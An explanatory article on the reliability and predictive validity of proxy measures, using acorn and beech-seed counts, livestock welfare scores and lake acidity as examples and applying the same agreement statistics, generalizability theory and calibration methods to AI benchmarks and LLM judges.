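# Reliability and predictive validity of proxy measures in ecology and AI evaluation

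## What is a proxy measure, and what are reliability and predictive validity?

A proxy measure is a quantity that people record because they think it indicates another quantity, called the outcome or criterion, that is harder to measure. Ecologists use proxies for the food supply of a forest or the welfare of a herd of cattle, which would take months to measure directly or could not be measured directly at all. People who evaluate artificial intelligence (AI) use a model's test results as a proxy because they cannot watch everything the model will do for its users.

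Reliability and predictive validity both affect how much a proxy should be trusted. Reliability is how closely repeated scorings of the same thing agree. Predictive validity is how well a score predicts an outcome observed separately and later. Each needs its own evidence, but investigators often collect evidence for only one.

### Counting acorns

Deer, bears, squirrels and woodpeckers eat acorns, and oaks regenerate from them, so wildlife managers and foresters both want to know the size of a year's crop. Nobody can count every acorn in a tall, leafy tree from the ground. *Determinants of Acorn Productivity Among Five Species of Oaks* (Koenig, Carmen and colleagues, 1991) describes a quick substitute used on 250 trees at Hastings Reservation in central California. Each autumn, before the acorns fell, two observers scanned different parts of a tree's canopy and each counted as many acorns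 as possible in 15 seconds. The sum of the two counts was the index of the crop. According to an article in Bay Nature, this takes a minute or two per tree.

The slower method is the seed trap, a container under the tree that catches a sample of what falls. *Estimating acorn crops using visual surveys* (Koenig, Knops and colleagues, 1994) compared the counts with two independent sets of trap data from three oak species at Hastings, and found significant correlations for all three. It attributes most of the scatter to three causes: sampling error, especially for trees with very small crops; the limit on how fast a person can count, which made trees with very large crops hard to tell apart; and animals taking acorns from the canopy before they could fall into a trap.

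Perry and Thill (1999), in *Estimating Mast Production* ("mast" is the nut crop of forest trees), ran a wider comparison in the Ouachita Mountains of Arkansas. They used five visual methods to estimate the acorn crop of white oaks in early September, then emptied traps under the same trees every two weeks until the last acorns had fallen. The table gives the correlation of each method with the logarithm of trapped acorns per square metre, for 105 trees. A correlation of 1 means the points lie on a rising straight line, and 0 means no linear relation.

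| Method | What the observer records | Correlation with traps |
|---|---|---|
| Koenig | Acorns counted in 30 seconds (log scale) | 0.87 |
| Whitehead | 0 to 10, summed from the share of crown with acorns, the share of twigs with acorns, and nuts per twig | 0.85 |
| Sharp | 0 (none) to 5 (bumper crop) | 0.85 |
| Modified Graves | 0 (none) to 4 (bumper crop) | 0.85 |
| Christisen-Kearby | 1 (few or none) to 9 (bumper crop) | 0.81 |

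The finer scales offered no advantage. Each step up the Graves and Sharp scales went with a significantly higher acorn density in the traps, while neighbouring levels on the nine- and ten-level scales overlapped. The correlations, however, describe a favourable set of trees. Perry and Thill started with 120 trees and excluded 13 where animals had damaged more than 85 per cent of the acorns, plus two that had full canopies but empty traps. They had good reason to exclude these trees, but excluding them also removed some of the largest disagreements between the counts and the traps.

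Perry and Thill did not test whether two observers would agree. One person did every survey to keep differences between observers out of the data. The Hastings routine does not test agreement either, because its two observers look at different parts of the tree and their counts are two halves of one score. They also gave each tree a 0-to-4 rating, but settled it by discussion. The correlation of 0.963 in the 1991 paper is between the count and that rating, which both came from the same two people.

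*Annual Oak Mast Yields from Visual Estimates* (Graves, 1980) tested agreement by having three observers independently sort the same 150 blue oaks into four classes, from no visible acorns to limbs sagging under the crop. All three chose the same class for 74 per cent of the trees. For the rest, two agreed and the third was one class away, most often because they disagreed about whether a tree had no acorns or one or two. The observers' average classes over all 150 trees were still nearly identical, at 2.25, 2.23 and 2.25. A manager comparing whole areas could therefore ignore who had done the survey, but the choice of observer could affect which individual trees a forester spared from logging.

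Graves also set traps under 100 trees, and the class correlated with acorns per trap at only 0.59, well below the 0.85 that Perry and Thill found for a modified version of the scale. The studies differ in oak species, trap layout and which trees they kept, so it is hard to say how much of the gap is due to the scale itself.

### Kinds of reliability and validity

Graves measured inter-rater agreement, which is reliability across raters who score the same items independently. Some of his 74 per cent agreement would have arisen by chance, which statistics such as Cohen's kappa correct for. Reliability within a rater is how closely one person's scores for the same item match on two occasions. When a machine does the scoring, the equivalent is reliability between runs, meaning whether the score stays the same when the machine scores the item again.

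Validity also comes in several kinds, whose names come from psychological and educational testing. A firm tests predictive validity if it gives applicants an aptitude test, files the results, and a year later compares them with how well the recruits do their jobs. If it instead gives the test to current staff and compares their scores with their current performance, it is testing concurrent validity, which is how well a score tracks an outcome measured at about the same time. Construct validity is broader and concerns how far the evidence supports reading the score as a measure of the quality it is named after, in this case aptitude.

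Many of the checks that ecologists call validation are concurrent, or close to it. Carevic, Alejano and colleagues (2014), in *Assessment and Comparison of the Visual Survey Method for Estimating Acorn Production*, made 30-second counts on Holm oaks in south-western Spain around the end of September and emptied traps from October to January. They describe the count as a way to predict production. It did come before the trap collections, but the trapped acorns were the ones already on the branches in September, minus what animals ate. A more demanding test would use an outcome that had not yet been determined when the observers counted. Graves's employer, the California Department of Fish and Game, meant to use the visual classes to forecast such an outcome, trends in squirrel populations. Testing that use would require comparing the acorn classes with several years of squirrel counts, which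 the 1980 paper does not include.

Lying time in cows is a proxy with doubtful construct validity. *How Can We Assess Positive Welfare in Ruminants?* (Mattiello, Battini and colleagues, 2019) reviewed it among other possible signs that cattle, sheep and goats are doing well. Cows lie longer on deeper bedding, so researchers use lying time as a measure of comfort. But cows may also lie longer when they are ill or lame, so researchers can record lying time accurately and still be wrong to interpret it as comfort. The review also looked for evidence of reliability within observers, between observers and on retest, and found that researchers had seldom addressed it.

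A score, such as a count of acorns caught in traps, can be valid for one use and poor for another. A third of the acorns that Perry and Thill collected were partly eaten or in fragments, and traps miss whatever animals carry off whole. Perry and Thill concluded that visual surveys may give the better estimate of food for wildlife, and traps the better estimate of seed for new trees. *Arboreal seed removal and insect damage in three California oaks* (Koenig, Knops and Carmen, 2002) used the gap between visual estimates and trap catches to work out how many acorns animals had removed. So the trap count, which serves as the outcome in most of these studies, is partly a proxy itself. Whitehead (1969) came closest to a direct measurement in this literature. According to Perry and Thill, he surveyed trees before harvest and counted all the nuts once the trees were on the ground.

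*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2026) describes a disagreement about validity among philosophers of measurement. Some treat it as a property of the instrument, for instance a causal link between the thing measured and the score. Others treat it as a property of how people interpret or use a score. The acorn case fits the second view better, since the same trap catch supports a conclusion about seedlings but misleads about squirrels.

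Ecologists use several terms for proxy measures, and use them loosely. Heink and Kowarik (2010), in *What are indicators?*, surveyed definitions of "indicator" and found some of them mutually exclusive. One definition requires a high correlation between the indicator and the thing indicated, which they call the indicandum; another requires only that the indicator describe the state of a system. "Surrogate" usually means a measurable stand-in for something like biodiversity. "Index" can mean several indicators combined into one unitless number, though in the acorn papers it means any relative score not expressed in acorns per square metre. A measure can have any of these names even if nobody has checked its reliability or validity.

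### The two steps of a check

First, to test a proxy's reliability, two or more raters independently score the same items. The items should cover the whole range, since raters easily agree about extreme cases such as bare trees. Second, to test predictive validity, the investigator measures the outcome separately for the same items, preferably using people who do not know the scores, and calculates how closely the scores and outcomes are related. If the relationship is strong enough, the same data can be used to calibrate the proxy, which means estimating the outcome that corresponds to each proxy value.

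Agreement in step one shows that the score depends more on the tree than on who is looking at it. Random differences between raters add noise, which weakens any relation between the score and the outcome. Agreement cannot reveal an error that every rater makes in the same direction. White oak acorns are typically green until they fall, and Perry and Thill note that they are harder to see among the leaves than the red acorns of northern red oak. Three observers could therefore undercount white oaks by the same amount and agree perfectly. Similarly, the 15-second limit lowers every observer's count on a tree with many acorns.

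Step two can catch such errors, provided that the outcome measurement does not share them. Its result applies to the raters, items and conditions in the study, and these can matter a good deal. Carevic and colleagues kept the same observers and trees for three seasons, and the share of variance that count and trap had in common (the square of the correlation) was 0.53 in the first, 0.79 in the second and 0.75 in the third. A weak result may mean that the proxy is poor, that the raters were inconsistent, or that the outcome measurement is at fault. For example, three small traps sample about 0.3 per cent of a tree's canopy area, against roughly 13 per cent for the visual count, according to an estimate that Perry and Thill quote from the 1994 study. A strong result from a single observer, like the one in Arkansas, does not show whether another observer would have matched it.

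### Proxies in AI evaluation

An AI model is a program that has learned from examples how to turn an input into an output. A language model takes in text and produces text in reply. People who build, buy or regulate models want to know how those models will perform in use. The usual proxy is a score on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Freiesleben and Zezulka describe the classic benchmark as having a problem to solve, a standard dataset split into training and evaluation portions, a metric, and a public leaderboard. Their example is MNIST, in which a model identifies handwritten digits in small grey images. Current methods get about 99.87 per cent right, so the test no longer separates good methods from better ones.

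The score on such a benchmark is an average. For a model f and n evaluation items,

R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

where xᵢ is an item, yᵢ its correct answer, and ℓ the penalty for a mismatch, for instance 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. R̂(f) estimates the expected error, R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], the average penalty over all the items that could have come from the same source. The estimate is sound if the evaluation items are independent of the model (so nobody trained it on them), if they are independent draws from one population, and if there are enough of them.

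Freiesleben and Zezulka call this step a generalisation inference, and it applies only to that population of items. Computer scientists have treated ImageNet, a benchmark for sorting photographs into classes, as a measure of progress in image classification in general. This requires extrapolating to other sets of images and arguing that the benchmark captures what people mean by image classification. In the acorn example, generalisation extends a 30-second count to the whole canopy, but it doesn't support conclusions about squirrels.

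Many of the tasks people now give language models, such as summarizing a report or advising on a dispute with a landlord, have no answer key, so evaluators need graders. Human raters read the outputs and either mark them against written criteria or pick the better of two. A large language model (LLM) judge does the same job by machine. The evaluator gives it the original request, one or more answers and the grading criteria, and it returns a mark or a preference. This costs far less than paying people to read thousands of answers. However, language models usually choose their words with some randomness, so the same judge may mark the same answer differently the second time, which makes reliability between runs a practical concern. The model under test varies in the same way, so a score can change even when the grading is constant.

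These scores stand in for outcomes that occur outside the test. A software company wants to know whether the code a model writes will keep working in its product, and a regulator wants to know whether a model that refused dangerous requests during testing will also refuse them after release. Observing either outcome takes time and access, so evaluators commonly check an LLM judge against human raters instead. This is a concurrent comparison with another proxy, like comparing a canopy count with a seed trap, and a close match does not show whether the answers were useful to the people who asked.

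## How is agreement between raters measured?

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of items to which two raters give the same score, called raw or observed agreement and written p_o. It is easy to explain, but it can make the raters look more reliable than they are. Two people who scored items without looking at them would still agree on some, and would agree more often if there were few categories or if both favoured the same one. Several statistics therefore compare the observed agreement with the agreement expected by chance.

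### Cohen's kappa

Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, is for two raters who sort the same items into categories:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_e is the agreement expected if each rater kept their own mix of labels but assigned them to items at random. It equals the share of items the first rater put in a category times the share the second rater put there, summed over all categories. Kappa divides the agreement beyond chance by the largest value it could take. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 when the raters agree as often as chance predicts, and negative when they agree less often.

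Suppose two surveyors each judge 100 sites to be good or poor, first in a mixed landscape and then in one where most sites are good.

| | Mixed landscape | Mostly good landscape |
|---|---|---|
| Both say good | 45 | 90 |
| Both say poor | 45 | 0 |
| Only the first says good | 5 | 5 |
| Only the second says good | 5 | 5 |
| Raw agreement (p_o) | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Chance agreement (p_e) | 0.50 | 0.905 |
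| Kappa | 0.80 | −0.05 |

In the mixed landscape, each surveyor calls half the sites good, so p_e = 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50 and kappa is 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.80. In the mostly good landscape, each calls 95 sites good, so p_e = 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905. The surveyors still agree on 90 of the 100 sites, but this is now slightly less than expected by chance, so kappa is −0.005 / 0.095, or about −0.05.

### When nearly every item gets the same score

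This drop in kappa is called the prevalence problem or the kappa paradox, and it is common in animal welfare surveys because most animals in a well-kept herd have nothing wrong with them. Harley, Stack and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of the Feasibility, Reliability, and Repeatability of Welfare Indicators*, tested a set of welfare scores on free-roaming Carneddau ponies in north Wales. One assessor scored 20 ponies twice, 7 to 17 days apart. For social contact, which records whether a pony has others within sight, the two scores matched for 19 of the 20 ponies, but kappa was 0. In the results table, "no agreement" appears beside the figure of 95 per cent. Scores for resting comfort matched for 18 of the 20, also with a kappa of 0.

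Kappa is exactly 0 whenever one of the two sets of scores contains only one category. If every pony had company on one visit and 19 of 20 had it on the other, p_o is 0.95 and p_e is 1 × 0.95, so the numerator is 0. The mismatch may have been a real change rather than an error, since Harley and colleagues mention a stallion who was away from his band on the first visit and back with it on the second.

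McDonald, Harley and Hockenhull (2024), in *A comparison of the welfare of free-ranging native pony herds*, adapted the same protocol for Dartmoor and Exmoor ponies and rescored 41 of them within three weeks. Four indicators (thermal comfort, skin and coat condition, coughing and social contact) had more than 90 per cent agreement but a kappa of 0. One person again did the scoring on both visits, so these figures measure reliability within a rater. Kappa is calculated the same way for two people, and Harley and colleagues also found a kappa of 0 between two assessors who agreed on thermal comfort 81 per cent of the time. LLM judges can show the same pattern when they grade answers for safety, according to *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026).

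When both raters put every item in the same category, kappa is 0 divided by 0, which is undefined. *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.00 for an attribute on which two raters agreed about all 14 models they scored. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation*, recommend giving the counts and marking the coefficient as not applicable, which is less likely to mislead.

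### Should welfare researchers replace kappa?

Giammarino, Mattiello and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of Inter-Observer Reliability of Animal Welfare Indicators*, looked for a better index of agreement for yes/no indicators. Two observers had checked 388 dairy goats on nine farms for udder asymmetry, defined as one half of the udder being at least a quarter longer than the other. The researchers chose farms where raw agreement ranged from 75 to 100 per cent and calculated the most popular agreement indices for each. Kappa was 0 on two farms with 95 and 97 per cent agreement, but 0.16 on the farm with 75 per cent agreement.

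They recommend either Bangdiwala's B or Gwet's AC1, with confidence intervals from bootstrapping (recalculating the index on many random resamples of the data). The recommendation covers only two observers and yes/no indicators. AC1 has the same form as kappa but calculates chance agreement, p_e, differently. For two categories, p_e is 2q(1 − q), where q is the average share of items that the raters put in one of them. When most items fall in one category, AC1's p_e shrinks, whereas kappa's grows. To calculate B, the number of items that both raters put in a category is squared, and these squares are summed over the categories. That sum is then divided by the sum, over categories, of the two raters' totals multiplied together. Both indices stayed near the raw agreement on most of the farms.

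Giammarino and colleagues preferred AC1 and B partly because they counted closeness to raw agreement as a mark of good performance. That standard is debatable, because raw agreement can mislead, which is the reason for correcting for chance, and an index that always stays close to it adds little. In the two landscapes above, AC1 rises from 0.80 in the mixed one to 0.89 in the mostly good one, and B rises from 0.81 to 0.90. Both indices are therefore higher for the survey in which the surveyors never agreed on any poor site, since every time one said "poor", the other said "good". If the purpose of the survey is to find poor sites, the kappa of −0.05 is the more useful warning.

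Similarly, two farms in the goat data both had 95 per cent agreement, but kappa was 0.64 on the first and 0 on the second, while AC1 was 0.94 and 0.95 respectively. On the first farm, the observers agreed about at least one goat in each category. On the second, one observer gave every goat the same score, so the data could not show whether both observers would identify the same udders as asymmetric.

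So a low kappa with high raw agreement usually means that the sample has too few cases of the rare category to judge how well the raters agree on it. The remedy is to add more of those cases rather than change the index, and Harley and colleagues hope to do this by testing their scores on other herds and in other seasons. Until then, the full table of joint labels is more informative than any single coefficient. Rao and Callison-Burch also ask for this table, because neither raw agreement nor kappa shows which of two raters is stricter.

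### Ordered classes and more than two raters

Plain kappa treats all disagreements as equal. On a scale from "no acorns" to "bumper crop", a disagreement between neighbouring classes matters less than one between the two ends. Weighted kappa takes account of this:

κ_w = 1 − (observed weighted disagreement) / (weighted disagreement expected by chance)

With linear weights, a disagreement counts in proportion to how many classes apart the two scores are. With quadratic weights, it counts in proportion to the square of that distance, so large disagreements have a much greater effect than small ones.

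The choice of weights can change kappa considerably. Suppose two observers sort 100 oaks into four classes, each putting 25 trees in every class. They agree on 74 trees and are one class apart on the other 26, similar to the pattern Graves found among his three observers. Plain kappa is (0.74 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.65. The average gap between the two scores is 0.26 classes, compared with 1.25 expected by chance, so linear weighted kappa is 0.79. The average squared gap is also 0.26, compared with 2.5 expected by chance, so quadratic weighted kappa is 0.90. A published weighted kappa is hard to interpret unless the weights are stated.

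Weighting kappa does not solve the prevalence problem. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a study of software that extracts legal issues from court decisions, ratings of the summaries' form matched exactly in 78.6 per cent of cases and never differed by more than one point. Yet both weighted kappas were −0.11, because the great majority of the ratings were the same.

Cohen's kappa and its weighted version measure agreement between one fixed pair of raters. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) warns that applying Cohen's kappa to other designs gives an invalid estimate and that nothing alerts the user to the problem. Fleiss's kappa works for three or more raters if every item has the same number of ratings.

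Krippendorff's alpha is more flexible:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the average distance between scores that different raters gave to the same item. D_e is the average distance between scores drawn at random from the whole pool, regardless of item. The investigator chooses a distance that suits the scale. For unordered categories it is 0 for a match and 1 for a mismatch, and for numbers it is usually the squared difference. Alpha uses whichever pairs of scores exist, so it can be calculated with missing scores and any number of raters. This suits a field survey in which each of five volunteers visits only some of the sites. However, alpha estimates chance agreement in much the same way as kappa. In the mostly good landscape alpha is also about −0.05, and on all nine goat farms it was within about 0.01 of kappa.

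### Counts and other numerical scores

For numerical scores, such as acorn counts, many investigators report the correlation between two raters. A correlation can be perfect even when the raters never give the same number. Suppose one observer counts 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 acorns on five trees, and a second counts 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70. A rank correlation replaces each count with its rank among that observer's counts. Both observers put the trees in the same order, so the rank correlation is 1. The ordinary (Pearson) correlation is also 1, because plotting one observer's counts against the other's gives a rising straight line. Both correlations would still be 1 if the second observer had counted 200 more acorns on every tree.

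The intraclass correlation can register the difference. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, start from a simple model of the score that rater j gives to item i:

x_ij = μ + r_i + c_j + v_ij

In this model μ is the overall mean, r_i is how far the item's true value lies from that mean, c_j is the rater's bias (a steady tendency to score high or low), and v_ij is everything else, which they call noise. If σ_r², σ_c² and σ_v² are the variances of the last three terms, there are two versions of the intraclass correlation:

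absolute agreement = σ_r² / (σ_r² + σ_c² + σ_v²)

consistency = σ_r² / (σ_r² + σ_v²)

In the example, the variance between trees is 250, the variance from rater bias is 200, and there is no noise. Consistency is therefore 1, but absolute agreement is 250 / 450, or 0.56.

The type of agreement needed depends on how the scores will be used. *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* explains that consistency is enough for choosing the highest and lowest items, while selection against a fixed threshold needs absolute agreement. For example, a forester who wants to spare the two best trees could use either observer's counts. If the rule is to spare every tree with more than 35 acorns, the first observer would spare two trees and the second would spare four.

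Liljequist and colleagues recommend calculating both versions. If they are nearly equal, bias between raters is probably small. If consistency is clearly higher, at least one rater scores systematically higher or lower than another, and the report should include both figures. A significance test can check for bias, but it may miss a real bias when there are few items and flag a trivial one when there are many.

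For yes/no scores, Rao and Callison-Burch show that kappa is never further from zero than the ordinary correlation, and that the two are equal only when both raters say "yes" equally often or when both statistics are zero. They also show that the usual rank correlations all equal the ordinary correlation on such data, so a study that lists three of them provides no more evidence than a study that lists one.

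The intraclass correlation has a problem similar to the prevalence problem, because it depends on how much the items vary. If raters have no bias and a noise variance of 25, their intraclass correlation is 0.90 on trees whose true counts have a variance of 225. On a more uniform stand with a variance of 25, it is 0.50, even though the raters count just as carefully. An intraclass correlation measured on one population of items may therefore not apply to another.

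*Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide for people who label text, sorts agreement statistics by the type of score, the number of raters and whether scores may be missing. The table sorts the main statistics the same way.

| Statistic | Type of score | Raters | Missing scores allowed? | Main caution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | Categories | Two at a time | No | Ignores chance |
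| Cohen's kappa | Unordered categories | Two | No | Falls when one category dominates |
| Fleiss's kappa | Unordered categories | Three or more | No | Falls when one category dominates |
| Weighted kappa | Ordered classes | Two | No | Depends on the weights |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Categories, ordered classes or numbers | Two or more | Yes | Depends on the choice of distance |
| Intraclass correlation | Numbers | Two or more | In some versions | Depends on how much the items differ |

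Measures of agreement can overlap. *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement from Stanford AIMS Lab, points out that quadratic weighted kappa, for example, estimates the intraclass correlation.

### Generalizability theory

The intraclass correlation separates a rater's steady bias from noise, but noise can have several causes that call for different remedies. Two acorn counts of the same tree may differ because of the observer, the light that morning, or an observer's difficulty with that kind of tree. Researchers can use generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972, to estimate how much each cause contributes and plan the next survey accordingly.

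The first step is to collect scores in which the possible causes vary separately. For example, three observers might each score the same 50 oaks on two mornings. Analysis of variance then splits the total variance into parts:

- **Tree:** real differences between trees, which the survey is meant to detect.
- **Rater:** some observers count more acorns than others on every tree.
- **Occasion:** all counts are higher on one morning than on the other.
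- **Tree by rater:** an observer does unusually badly on certain trees, perhaps those with green acorns among the leaves.
- **Tree by occasion:** certain trees are harder to see on one of the mornings.
- **Rater by occasion:** an observer is tired on one morning and counts fewer acorns on every tree.
- **Remainder:** the three-way interaction and random error, which cannot be told apart unless observers score the same tree more than once on the same morning.

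The second step is to work out how reliable the average score would be under different plans. If the purpose is to rank the trees, and every observer scores every tree, an observer who is generous to all of them does no harm. Only the parts that affect some trees more than others count as error. With n_r raters and n_o occasions, the generalizability coefficient is

G = σ²_tree / (σ²_tree + σ²_tree×rater / n_r + σ²_tree×occasion / n_o + σ²_remainder / (n_r × n_o))

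Suppose the first survey gives variances of 50 for tree, 20 for tree by rater, 5 for tree by occasion and 25 for the remainder. One observer on one morning would have a G of 50 / 100, or 0.50. Four counts by the same observer on different mornings would raise G to 0.65, and four counts by different observers on the same morning would raise it to 0.75. A manager who wanted 0.80 from a single morning would need six observers. Adding observers could never raise G above 0.91 for a one-morning survey, because it doesn't correct for trees that are hard to see that day.

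If the actual number of acorns matters, and not just the ranking, the denominator must also include the rater, occasion and rater-by-occasion variances, divided respectively by the number of raters, the number of occasions and the product of the two. The same method works for AI evaluation, with models in place of trees and test questions in place of mornings. Stanford AIMS Lab stresses that money should go toward reducing the largest source of error, since adding questions to a test does not help much if most of the error comes from the graders.

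### What counts as good agreement?

Researchers often describe agreement as "substantial" or "excellent", but these labels have no standard definition. The best-known labels for kappa come from a 1977 paper by the statisticians Richard Landis and Gary Koch. They called values up to 0.20 slight, up to 0.40 fair, up to 0.60 moderate, up to 0.80 substantial, and anything higher almost perfect, and acknowledged that the divisions were arbitrary. Douglas Altman's 1991 medical statistics textbook, which both pony studies follow, keeps the same boundaries but calls the top two bands "good" and "very good". Joseph Fleiss used three bands, with "excellent" starting at about 0.75. Giammarino and colleagues credit Fleiss's bands to Landis and Koch, which suggests that researchers use the labels loosely. The labels also appear in AI research, where *Judge's Verdict* (2025) applies "substantial" and "almost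 perfect" to LLM judges.

Researchers interpret the intraclass correlation using at least two competing scales. *Stable tendencies in spontaneous working memory usage during flexible behaviour* uses Koo and Li's scale, on which reliability is excellent only above 0.90 and poor below 0.50. *Systematic CT evaluation of reduction and hardware positioning* rates scans of heel fractures using Cicchetti's scale, on which reliability is excellent from 0.75 and poor only below 0.40. A value of 0.78 would therefore be "good" in the first paper and "excellent" in the second.

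The labels also do not carry over between statistics. For the same data, agreement between the two observers who sorted 100 oaks would be "substantial" by plain kappa and "almost perfect" by quadratic weighted kappa. Liljequist and colleagues argue that whether a value is good enough should depend on what the measurement is for.

A single label also hides how uncertain the estimate is, especially in small studies. When Harley and colleagues compared two assessors' body condition scores for one group of ponies, the weighted kappa was 0.57, which is "moderate" on Altman's scale. Its 95 per cent confidence interval ran from −0.12 to 1.0, which covers every label on the scale, from "poor" to "very good".

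## How is a proxy tested against the outcome it stands for?

The second step in checking a proxy is to compare its scores with the outcome. Barton, Pierson and colleagues argue in *Learning from clinical medicine to improve the use of surrogates in ecology* that most ecological work on proxies stops at correlations and gives little information about how well the proxies predict, or under what circumstances. They suggest borrowing the methods medical researchers use to check substitute measures in clinical trials.

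### Planning the test

The investigator should choose the outcome, and decide how strong a relation would count as success, before seeing any results. Otherwise they could easily try several outcomes and report only the one that worked. If a proxy is unrelated to 20 independent outcomes, the chance that at least one will show a "significant" relation at the 5 per cent level is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 per cent.

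*RehearsalBench* (Siddiqui and Perera, 2026) tests how well language models forecast the effects of changes to simulated bank call centres, such as a cut in staff. Siddiqui and Perera wanted to know whether the models that forecast best in the simulation would also forecast best for changes that real organisations had made. Before running the benchmark, they wrote down five criteria, including a rank correlation of at least 0.6 between the two rankings of models. The correlation was 0.92, for 12 models and 33 real changes. However, they settled on the final set of 33 changes after the benchmark results were in, which left some room for the results to influence the selection.

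Keeping the outcome independent of the proxy takes extra care with language models, because a model's training data may describe the outcome, and its forecast would then rely partly on recalled information. Siddiqui and Perera therefore disguised the organisations and dates, asked each model about the outcomes, and dropped 29 pairings of a model with a change because the model seemed to have prior knowledge of the result.

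A proxy should be tested on cases similar to those in which people will use it. *BenchScope* (Sha and Zhao, 2026) compared scores on two benchmarks, MATH for mathematics and MuSR for reasoning. The rank correlation was about +0.5 across 4,576 models, but −0.64 in a subset of 188 mostly well-known models. The paper attributes the change of sign largely to the sizes of the models in each group. Larger models generally do better on both tests, which produces a positive correlation when sizes vary widely. Among models with 14 to 35 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), the correlation was −0.68. Someone choosing between models of similar size would therefore be misled by the correlation for all 4,576.

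### Fitting the relation: beech seeds

The investigator has to fit an equation to find the outcome that corresponds to a particular score, the size of the likely error, and whether the relationship is linear, because a correlation does not give any of these.

Foest, Bogdziewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing two ground-based seed count methods and their effect on masting metrics*, tested a quick measure of the European beech seed crop against a slower one. The proxy is a timed count, in which an observer picks up seeds under a tree for 3.5 minutes and doubles the total. For comparison, the researchers collected every seed from nine small squares of ground, called quadrats, with a combined area of one square metre. They marked out the quadrats first and excluded the seeds inside them from the timed count, so no seed contributed to both measurements. One observer could do timed counts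 under about six trees an hour, whereas two or three people needed a working day to sample nine trees with quadrats.

The study had 59 samples from 48 trees at five sites. If T is the timed count and Q is the number of seeds per square metre in the quadrats,

T ≈ −130.4 + 56.6 ln(1 + Q)

where ln is the natural logarithm. The marginal R² is 0.74, which means that quadrat density alone explains 74 per cent of the variance in the timed counts, leaving aside any differences between sites and trees. At Q = 100 the equation gives a timed count of about 131, and at Q = 800 it gives about 248. Eight times as much seed therefore less than doubles the count. The likely reason is the same as for timed acorn counts, a limit on how fast an observer can work.

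A straight-line fit was also highly significant, so a significance test alone would not have revealed the curve. Foest and colleagues found it by comparing the linear and logarithmic models with AICc, a measure of fit that penalises extra complexity. The logarithmic model was clearly better.

To estimate seed density from a timed count, they fitted a separate equation with the variables the other way round:

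ln(1 + Q) ≈ 2.955 + 0.013 T

Rearranging the first equation does not give this one. For a count of 248, the rearranged equation gives 800 seeds per square metre, but this one gives roughly 480. When points are scattered around a line, a very high count is usually partly due to luck, so the best estimate of the density is less extreme. Anyone calibrating a proxy should fit the equation that predicts the outcome from the proxy, because that is the prediction people will use the proxy to make.

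The second equation has an R² of 0.77, but its estimate for a single tree is imprecise. The residuals have a standard deviation of 0.495 on the log scale, so about 95 per cent of trees should lie within a factor of 2.6 of the estimate. For a timed count of 131, the estimate is about 104 seeds per square metre, with a likely range from about 40 to 280. That range may be narrow enough to tell a poor crop from a heavy one, but not to rank two trees with similar counts.

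### Comparisons at the top of a scale

The flattening matters most for the heaviest crops. Going from 100 to 200 seeds per square metre adds about 39 to the expected timed count, while going from 700 to 800 adds about 8. Timed counts scatter with a standard deviation of about 32, so a single count can hardly detect the second difference. Converting counts back into densities does not recover the lost detail, because a small error in a high count becomes a large error in the estimated density. Foest and colleagues therefore did not apply their equation to counts above 270, the highest in their sample.

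AI benchmarks such as MNIST, on which the best models are nearly perfect, similarly do little to distinguish between those models. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) examined five benchmarks question by question and found each one least informative about the models at the top of its range. *Balance of Benchmarks* (2026) includes pairs of models that both answered at least 171 of 180 questions correctly and differed by one answer, or 0.56 percentage points. The standard error of a 95 per cent score on 180 questions is about 1.6 points, so such a gap is weak evidence that one model is better. The correlation across all models can still be high, because most of it comes from the easy comparisons between weak and strong models.

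### Yes-or-no outcomes

Sometimes the outcome is an event, such as whether a lake turns acidic, and the user needs a warning rather than an estimate. Murtaugh (1996), in *The Statistical Evaluation of Ecological Indicators*, adapted a method for this from signal detection theory, which medical researchers already used to evaluate diagnostic tests. The investigator picks a cutoff, treats every case on one side of it as a warning, and compares the warnings with what happened:

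sensitivity = cases with the event that got a warning / all cases with the event

specificity = cases without the event that got no warning / all cases without the event

Murtaugh's example uses 87 lakes and streams in the north-eastern United States. Water can become acidic during brief bursts of runoff, which are hard to observe, so scientists wanted to predict these episodes from the water's usual capacity to neutralise acid. With a cutoff of 40 micromoles of charge per litre, the proxy correctly predicted an acid episode in 41 of the 52 waters that had one, a sensitivity of 0.79, and correctly predicted no episode in 29 of the 35 that had none, a specificity of 0.83.

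A higher cutoff would have caught more episodes but raised more false alarms. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows this trade-off by plotting sensitivity against specificity for every possible cutoff. The area under the curve is the chance that a randomly chosen case with the event has a riskier proxy score than a randomly chosen case without it. An area of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The curve depends only on the order of the scores, so investigators don't need to know the shape of the relation between the proxy and the outcome. They must still choose a cutoff based on how serious each kind of mistake would be. Murtaugh suggests favouring sensitivity when missing an event would have very serious consequences, as with an acute pollution episode.

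A manager who has just received a warning wants to know how likely it is to be right. This is the positive predictive value (PPV), which depends on how common the event is. If p is the base rate, the share of all cases that have the event, then

PPV = (sensitivity × p) / (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p))

Suppose sensitivity and specificity are both 0.9 and that 5 per cent of sites are polluted. Of 1,000 sites, 50 are polluted and 45 of those get a warning. The other 950 are clean, but 95 of them get a warning too. Only 45 of the 140 warnings are correct, so the PPV is about 0.32. The table repeats the calculation for other base rates.

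| Base rate | Correct warnings per 1,000 sites | False warnings per 1,000 sites | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 450 | 50 | 0.90 |
| 20% | 180 | 80 | 0.69 |
| 5% | 45 | 95 | 0.32 |
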